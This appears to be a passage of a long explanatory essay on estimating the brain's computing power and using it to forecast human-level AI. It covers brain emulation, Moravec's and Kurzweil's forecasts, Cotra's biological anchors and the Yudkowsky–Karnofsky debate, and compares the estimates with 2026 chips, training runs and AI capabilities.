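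Researchers got these ideas by recording from single cells with electrodes and watching animals learn, long before anyone could map a whole fly brain, so none required a connectome. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* compares inferring from the brain's complexity that AI must be far off to doubting flying machines because they don't flap. The analogy is fair up to a point, because the Wright brothers could see that their machine flew without knowing how feathers work, and AI developers can likewise test a system on the tasks they care about.

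Researchers in NeuroAI, which studies brains and AI together, now make larger claims. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, or measures of error, each of which trains a different part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) says that any theory of cortical learning must approximate a general learning algorithm known to scale up to human-level intelligence, rely on circuits the brain is known to have, and explain in detail how the biology carries out the algorithm.

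The first test uses AI as the standard. If the cortex does roughly what AI systems already do, neuroscientists will learn a lot from that, but engineers will learn little. Engineers would gain more if the cortex learns in a different way that needs much less data, as human learning seems to.

### Could an emulation come first?

Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, guessed in 2025 that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. He thought a human emulation might follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He made both guesses conditional on success with a much smaller brain, and said the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than that.

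A 2026 analysis of emulation and the AI transition concludes that human-level AI will almost certainly come before brain emulation. It forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Very capable AI could then speed up work on emulation, but only so far, because some of that work is physical. Learning how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would each add two to four months, for a total of 7 to 20 months if little goes wrong.

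An emulation would be expensive to run. The analysis assumes that one emulation needs about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per chip per hour, which comes to $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The chip count may be too low, because the analysis also estimates 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data, which would fill the memory of 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each.

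Some people want emulations anyway, because they might be safer than other AI. Byrnes would like an emulation of a specific person, both kind and clever, in a file that nobody could understand or modify. Many fast copies of that person could then work on making AI safe. He doesn't think this is achievable. In his view, anyone able to build an emulation would have to understand the brain's algorithms, and other people could then use them to build something more dangerous, such as a mind with ten times as much cortex and no drive except to raise a share price. He guesses that brain-like AI of this kind would arrive at most a couple of years after the first emulations.

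*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also warns about revealing the brain's learning algorithm, but says that mapping the brain's wiring without seeking the algorithm may do more good than harm. Byrnes also supports mapping a human connectome, which both his preferred route and Hanson's would require.

An emulation could also be untrustworthy because a scan could easily miss chemistry that affects how people learn and feel. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all act by altering this chemistry. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might talk like the original for a few minutes, then gradually become a different person. The 2026 analysis warns that it could be "effectively drunk or insane". Its author thinks emulations could reduce the risks from AI mainly if governments halted AI development for long enough to build them, and puts the chance that such a halt happens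 and emulations prove useful, both together, at about 1%.

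## From operations per second to forecasts of human-level AI

An estimate of the brain's computing power gives no date for human-level AI by itself. The classic forecasts rest on three premises:

1. A computer needs F operations per second to do what a brain does.
2. Computers that fast will be affordable in year Y.
3. The software will follow soon after.

Moravec and Kurzweil both argued this way. Some of the dates below come from Moravec's history of his forecasts, and others from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argues against the whole approach.

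| Forecast | F, operations per second | Machine | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | After about ten years of Apollo-scale effort |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A supercomputer | About 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | About 2020 |
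| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | About 2020 |

The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed price of the machine. In 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second 10 to 20 years before a $10,000 machine did. Supercomputers got there sooner than he expected. He reports that Virginia Tech passed 10^13 in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 1998 he chose a price of $1,000 because he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were much cheaper.

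Kurzweil also expected progress to speed up. In 2001 he projected that a $1,000 computer would match one human brain in 2023 and ten billion in 2049. That is 33 doublings in 26 years, or about one every nine months.

### How an error in F changes the date

If the computing you can buy for a given price doubles at a steady rate, then

delay = doubling time × log2(true F ÷ assumed F)

If matching a brain takes a thousand times more computing power than a forecaster assumed, the hardware arrives about ten doublings late, because a thousand is about 2^10. Moravec estimated that a doubling took two years for decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The delay would be 20, 15 or 10 years, depending on which rate continued.

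Kurzweil's F in 1999 was 200 times Moravec's, which is almost eight doublings, yet they gave similar dates because Kurzweil expected faster growth. Carlsmith's range for F, from 10^13 to 10^17, covers about 13 doublings, which would take 13 years if each took one year and 33 years if each took two and a half. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about F and only moderately wrong about the year, but an error in the growth rate shifts the date more in longer forecasts.

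### Does software follow hardware?

A fast computer does nothing without a program, so the forecasts also depend on the third premise. When Moravec was a student in the 1970s, his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) blamed slow computers instead. Computing had been getting cheaper for decades, but AI laboratories used the savings to buy smaller and cheaper machines, so a researcher in 1990 still had only about 1 MIPS. Serious analysis of a single image took hours. Over the next ten years the figure rose to 1,000 MIPS, and robots began to map offices and drive across whole countries with little help.

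Faster machines also changed the kind of software people could write. At 10 MIPS, programs read printed text using letter shapes that programmers had described by hand. Above 100 MIPS, as Moravec had noted in 1998, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He thought researchers could reach human-level AI without any great theoretical insight, by taking small steps that each faster machine made possible.

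This is a good argument that AI research needs fast computers, and the success of very large neural networks has strengthened it. But it gives little idea of how long the wait will be once the computers exist. Moravec guessed in 2000 that robots with 5,000 MIPS and roughly a lizard's abilities might be doing almost any simple chore by 2010. Desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before then, and no such robot appeared. The wait has been even longer for the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons computers have been fast enough to simulate since 1985.

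His main forecast had the same problem. Nvidia's V100 chip, which came out in 2017 and cost about $10,000, performs 10^14 low-precision FLOP/s. That is about ten times the F of his 1988 forecast, though instructions convert only loosely to FLOP. The chip matched the price he named and arrived before his date, but human-level AI did not soon follow. Kurzweil's 2005 book allowed for a delay, forecasting good software models of intelligence by the mid-2020s and human-level machines by 2029.

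A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue defends a weaker version of the premise. The computing available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few, so computing probably explains more of the progress. This is a reason to measure computing carefully when forecasting AI, but it doesn't establish how much computing will be enough.

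### From running a brain to training one

F is also the wrong quantity for modern AI, because it leaves out training. Moravec saw in 1998 that training would matter, but he left the computers needed for it out of his forecast. He expected factories to use supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to learn from large sets of examples, and then copy the results into every robot. Being able to copy the results is also a good reason to spend $20 million on a machine that imitates one person.

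*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) focuses on training compute. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's study. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she pictured a single trained model that people copy and use everywhere. It need not match human ability at everything, so the bar is somewhat lower than human-level AI.

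Her simplest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up and learns. She took 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This was only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Cotra thought it was too low, because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a rough idea of what faces look like. Cotra therefore multiplied the total by 1,000, a factor she admitted was somewhat arbitrary, to get 10^27.

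The evolution anchor counts the computing in every animal brain since the first neurons. Most of it comes from tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra assumed 10^21 of them alive at any time, each needing 10^4 FLOP/s, for about 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The figure for each worm depends on how detailed the simulation is, as it does for human brains. With the Hodgkin-Huxley model described earlier, a worm needs almost 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to about 4 × 10^45. The total also leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. But it may be far more than engineers need. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computing than one second of evolution by this count. If engineers needed as much computing as evolution did, AlphaStar would be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

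### Neural networks and the genome

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that combine the size of the brain with what researchers know about training neural networks. They use this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines the "effective horizon" as the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. It may be about one word for a program learning to write grammatical English, but could be months or years for one learning to acquire new skills over several months.

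Cotra assumed that the model would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She estimated the number of horizons needed for training from how much more data bigger networks need. If training takes 10^13 horizons, the number Yudkowsky quotes, it requires 10^29 FLOP with a one-second horizon, 3.6 × 10^32 with a one-hour horizon and about 3 × 10^36 with a one-year horizon. Cotra used a range of values for every input, so her medians differ from these calculations.

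The genome anchor keeps the large model and the long horizons but assumes that training has to find only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Engineers would need a design that does millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, whereas ordinary networks do 1 to 100. Cotra also applied this reasoning to mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. It implied that training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games quickly would have cost only $2.25 million in 2020, but nobody had trained such a model.

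| Anchor | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Between the short- and long-horizon figures | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

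Cotra gave the human lifetime anchor a low weight partly for an economic reason. Training AlphaStar cost about $1 million, and she thought rich companies would already have spent far more if doing so could produce transformative AI. She therefore ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's training compute and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP, which removed about 30% of the anchor's probability.

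To turn the totals into dates, she forecast when that much computing would become affordable. She assumed that computing per dollar would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it levelled off at about 1% of the largest country's economic output. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's discussion of the report on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

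Strictly, these are dates when training might become affordable. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability of human-level AI in the next few years, when data or safety testing could still be missing, and to underestimate it for the 2070s, by which time people would probably have found another way to build it.

### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky thinks better inputs can't make this kind of forecast reliable. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only of the first. The brain is a single data point on the third, and it was produced by evolution, which works nothing like an engineer.

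He compares computing power with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computing power just as differently. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do huge numbers of operations at once. A chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another, and could often do the same job with far fewer operations.

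In Yudkowsky's historical examples, each new forecaster thought the last one had merely picked the wrong biological quantity. Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a brain. Around 2006, someone on the internet pointed out that evolution had needed far more to produce one, and put the total at about 10^43 operations. Cotra then replaced evolution with neural network training. Yudkowsky includes his younger self, who in 1999 named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could take off by improving itself, and who once wore a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005".

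He also cites "Platt's law", the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away when she published it.

Cotra's model already assumes that better algorithms steadily halve the computing a task needs, but Yudkowsky doubts that a steady halving can represent their effect. Her rate, projected backwards, implies that methods from 2006 could match any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times the computing. In 2006 researchers barely knew how to train a network with many layers, and adding computing to the methods they had didn't help much. This is his strongest point against the model, because discoveries such as how to train those networks can make a task possible as well as reduce the computing it needs.

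### Do the anchors set an upper limit?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021). He said the critique mostly attacks a claim Cotra didn't make, that developers would use today's methods. He argued that if a brute-force method becomes affordable in some year, developers will probably have succeeded by then, whether with that method or a cheaper one. He had already defended the model this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date and that a new invention would only bring the date forward.

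The limit holds only if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky doubted this in his dialogue. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a design not far from GPT-3 would be a strong contender. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander finds that larger training runs kept producing better models in a fairly predictable way. Developers also added new techniques, notably letting models do more computing before they answer, so this isn't a clean test of the design Yudkowsky had in mind.

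In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also raises a problem within his own position. He says that Cotra's dates are predictably too late, but also that her calculation sets no upper limit. If the method she describes might never work, her dates could as easily be too early. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this objection and separates his claim that the biological estimate tells us very little from his expectation, held for other reasons, that AI will come sooner.

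One of Karnofsky's commenters accepted that re-running evolution would set a limit but thought the number was too large to be useful. Karnofsky replied that, in Cotra's model, even the evolution anchor gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That figure depends on decades of further growth in computing and uses the 10^41 total, which leaves out the animals' surroundings. Another commenter worried more about training data, because extra computing is of little use without tasks that teach the right skills.

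Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if it had shown roughly insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting those conditions. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the forecast rest mostly on AI's track record rather than on biology. If more computation reliably produces better AI, the brain only suggests roughly how much further the trend has to go.

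He was also unimpressed by Platt's law, because past forecasts fit it only loosely and his own median was 40 years away. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he took to mean 2010 to 2020, had been impressively good, because most people at the time would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. Yudkowsky replied that a forecast with a range that wide can be close to the truth by coincidence, even if the reasoning behind it is unsound.

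### Which inputs proved wrong

Later work has focused on the growth rates, which people can check. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data, and Alexander used the comparison to work out what had gone wrong with Cotra's model. The table shows how much each quantity grows in a year. The forecast for computing is the combined figure divided by the figure for algorithms.

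| Input | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Effective computing grows about 600-fold in five years at the forecast rate and about 140,000-fold at Epoch AI's. Alexander treats the gap to human-level AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved to 2030.

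Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards it directly. Epoch AI's figure amounts to a halving every seven or eight months, so her estimate would have been too slow even without that adjustment. Alexander thinks the rates differ because matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while the most advanced models still had a lot. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

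A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had warned that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, though his main complaint was that the overall forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some growth rates and ranges for other inputs.

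The strange-looking anchors made less difference. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He rules out horizons of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He seems to confuse the length of a task with the horizon used in training. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, may still be able to do a task that takes hours. If so, the short-horizon anchor could be closer to the truth than he suggests.

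Alexander thinks the method did well apart from one bad input, and points out that Crox's date of 2030 fits what many people now expect. But this agreement is weak support, because those expectations could also be wrong. The data on growth can't be used to determine whether transformative AI needs 10^27 FLOP or 10^38. To find out, someone would have to train such a system and count the FLOP, and even then the count would only be the amount that was enough with that year's methods.

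## Comparing the estimates with the AI systems that now exist

AI developers now own far more computing power than most estimates assign to a human brain. A single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does. The table compares the chip with a very large data center and the brain.

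| | One H100 | New Carlisle data center | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, FLOP/s | 10^15 | 7 × 10^20 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | About 56 petabytes | 60 to 600 terabytes |
| Power | 700 watts | 1.1 gigawatts | 20 watts |
| Price | $34,000 | $35 billion | |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the chip's price. New Carlisle is an Amazon and Anthropic site that Epoch AI rates as equal to 700,000 H100s. Its memory figure assumes 80 gigabytes per H100. The brain's speed is Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and its memory figure covers only the storage needed for synaptic strengths. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, New Carlisle has the speed of 700,000 brains but only enough memory for the synaptic strengths of 90 to 900 brains. It uses as much power as 55 million brains. The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's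 *AI chips*.

Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, is much faster than the H100. Nvidia announced it with 288 gigabytes of memory and a top speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but that speed is for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia publishes no list price for the chip. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported that racks of 72 Rubin chips led a new industry test of how fast hardware runs AI agents.

When 10^15 FLOP/s became cheap depends on the buyer and the precision. A company could buy it for $34,000 in 2022. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card launched at $1,999 in 2025, performs about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and half that with 8-bit numbers. Moravec's 1998 forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s was therefore about right. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 by about 2020, but in 2025 it bought less than a tenth of that.

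Lower precision accounts for part of this progress. Halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

### Running a language model

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and each of these active parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

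running FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with its weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token. Writing 50 tokens a second therefore takes 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a third of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range. A person talks at about a fifteenth of that speed, at which the model would need 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The companies with the best closed models don't publish how large those models are, but even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only 10^14 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second.

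The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each new token with every token before it. In a standard model, this takes roughly 4 × layers × width × context length FLOP per new token. With 60 layers, each 8,000 numbers wide, and 100,000 earlier tokens, this comes to 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, three times what Kimi K2's parameters need. Long contexts are now common because AI agents carry a growing history of their work from step to step. Shan, Ibarra and colleagues (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that spending on running models is moving towards such agents.

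A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or a company may run a thousand copies on one problem. A thousand copies of Kimi K2 need 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting the computation used to process context. If the question is how much computing power it takes to match one person's work, the fair comparison may be between one brain and all the copies together.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic for AI systems, as it is for brain simulations. At one byte each, Kimi K2's parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fills the memory of 13 H100s, yet serving one user takes only 0.3% of a single H100's arithmetic capacity. Reading the 32 gigabytes of active parameters 50 times a second takes about half of one chip's memory bandwidth. Companies therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times after reading it. In *Changing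 how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Using that index, Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that one gaming card will probably be plenty for human-level AI at human speed. For compute, it adjusts the result of Carlsmith's mechanistic method modestly downwards. For memory, it estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit easily in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. The memory claim is bolder than the compute claim. At 4.7 bits per synapse, it implies that the brain's useful knowledge takes up only one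 bit in every 4,700 it could store. Nobody has yet shown that such a compact program exists, and Kimi K2 still can't do everything a person can, even though it needs 80 times as much memory as the 12.5-gigabyte estimate.

The compute needed to perform a given task also keeps falling. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Much of this decline comes from smaller or better-trained models rather than cheaper chips, so the FLOP/s of today's models is a poor guide to the minimum a task requires.

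### Training compute and the biological anchors

Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The other totals below are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows each total divided by Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP.

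| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. Grok 4's training run, from 2025, is the largest it has been able to estimate. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the biggest would be around 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026 if the trend has held. The number of lifetimes is as uncertain as the brain estimate used to calculate it. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used as much computation as a human brain performs in between 5 and 50,000 lifetimes.

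Cotra's anchors estimate how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, matching Grok 4's 2025 training run with 2020 algorithms would take about 240 times as much computation, or 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is more than a hundred times her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^27 FLOP, but about one-eightieth of her short-horizon anchor and a trillionth of her evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP.

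Developers have used far more computation to train Grok 4 than the lifetime anchor's estimate for transformative AI, and Grok 4 was not transformative. This counts against the anchor as a forecast of what engineers would need. It doesn't show that a brain uses more than 10^15 FLOP/s, because a child may learn more from each operation than Grok 4 did.

More compute has not always produced a better model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and got a stronger system by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was initially trained on more data than any earlier model but was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

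### Why people need so much less text

Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours every day would take in 1.7 billion words by the age of 32. A more realistic 30,000 words a day gives 350 million. The model trained on at least 7,000 times as much language as a person takes in by that age, and probably more than 30,000 times as much.

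People also learn by seeing, touching and doing. Meister estimates that the eye's light-sensitive cells take in 10^9 bits a second. At that rate, 32 years of waking life supply roughly 7 × 10^17 bits, thousands of times more data than Kimi K2's training text. But if we count only the 10 bits a second that perception extracts, the person gets tens of thousands of times less data than the model. Vision also can't account for all human learning, because people born blind still become fluent speakers.

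A language model learns more from its training text than any one person knows, including law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. A model that only had to match one person's knowledge might need less text.

Network size probably matters too. Larger networks tend to learn more from each example, and the brain has at least 100 times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has parameters. Developers could train a larger network on less text, but text has been cheap, and a larger network would cost more to run.

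Or the brain may have a better way of learning. Evolution could have produced it, since a learning rule is small enough to fit in the genome, unlike knowledge of a language such as French. People also choose what to look at, test their guesses and keep learning from experience. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) names data efficiency and continual learning as the two most plausible limits of current methods, though one of its forecasters thinks both could reach human level within a few years.

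The importance of brain research to AI depends on which explanation is right. If network size accounts for most of the gap, faster computers will close it without help from neuroscience.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The best systems now do original mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions.

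Ordinary office work has been harder to automate than those scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these models' successors also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

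AI models are also weak at learning on the job. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. In July, its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. In another test, models worked alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs from scratch, and the best scored 56%. Both results predate the newest models.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. No system has met the higher standard of human-level AI across the full range of tasks.

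### Did computing power set the pace?

Moravec said that the lack of faster computers was holding AI back, and the record mostly supports him. Nvidia's P100 chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and could do about 10^13 FLOP/s, three times the rate required to generate 50 tokens a second with Kimi K2. With enough memory, a handful of these chips could have run a similar model nine years before Kimi K2 existed. But training it on one P100 would have taken almost 10,000 years. There was too little computing power for training, which Moravec had left out of his forecast.

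By Epoch AI's growth rates, better algorithms also supplied almost half of the recent growth in effective compute. This is less of a problem for Moravec's view than it seems, because researchers need computers to find better algorithms. AI companies spend heavily on experiments to learn which training methods work before they commit to a large run, according to Transformer.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that forecasts based on the brain have "a surprisingly good track record". It cites Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who both predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Their forecasts do look better than most from that time. But Moravec, whom it also praises, predicted 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999, and with two dates 30 years apart, he had a good chance of being roughly right with one of them.

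The agreement in timing could also be a coincidence, because when computing grows quickly, even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date only a little. At the fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs, an error of a factor of 10,000 shifts the date by less than six years. Astral Codex Ten says it is "still hard to tell" whether Cotra's averaging of anchors worked as intended or was just lucky.

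The brain estimates have hardly been tested. Carlsmith claims that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough with the right software. Neither a failure at that speed nor a success with less would prove him wrong, because the failure may be due to the software and the success would mean the machine uses a more efficient method than the brain's. The training anchors are easier to test, since each is an amount of computing that someone can eventually use, but only the lifetime anchor has been tested so far.

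### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't use the brain to estimate how much computing human-level AI will need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that trends in AI's own performance are now better evidence. Its main measure was the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish, as timed by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

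By November the group's timelines had become much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from a METR report that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier pace. They all expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI company would prefer automated researchers working alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their methods, none of which starts from the brain, extrapolate measures such as the share of research tasks that AI can do and the quality of its research judgement.

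A larger panel expects artificial general intelligence to take longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The survey closed in May, before the autumn's proofs. Its published summary covers benchmarks and AI's effects on society, but not the brain.

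The panel's definition does limit how much compute the AI can use when it runs. The AI must outperform 90% of professionals on most of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. For work that costs $50 an hour, the limit is $250 an hour, enough to rent 125 H100s at $2 an hour each. Together these chips perform about 10^17 FLOP/s, so even a machine at the top of Carlsmith's range could meet the cost limit if its software used most of the chips' capacity.

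Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy still uses a brain estimate, because it takes the training compute for human-level AI from Cotra's anchors. It then adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. With its median settings, it gives a date of 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, discussed GATE on a Future of Life Institute podcast, including what evolution and the brain's efficiency suggest about how much computing power human-level AI will need.
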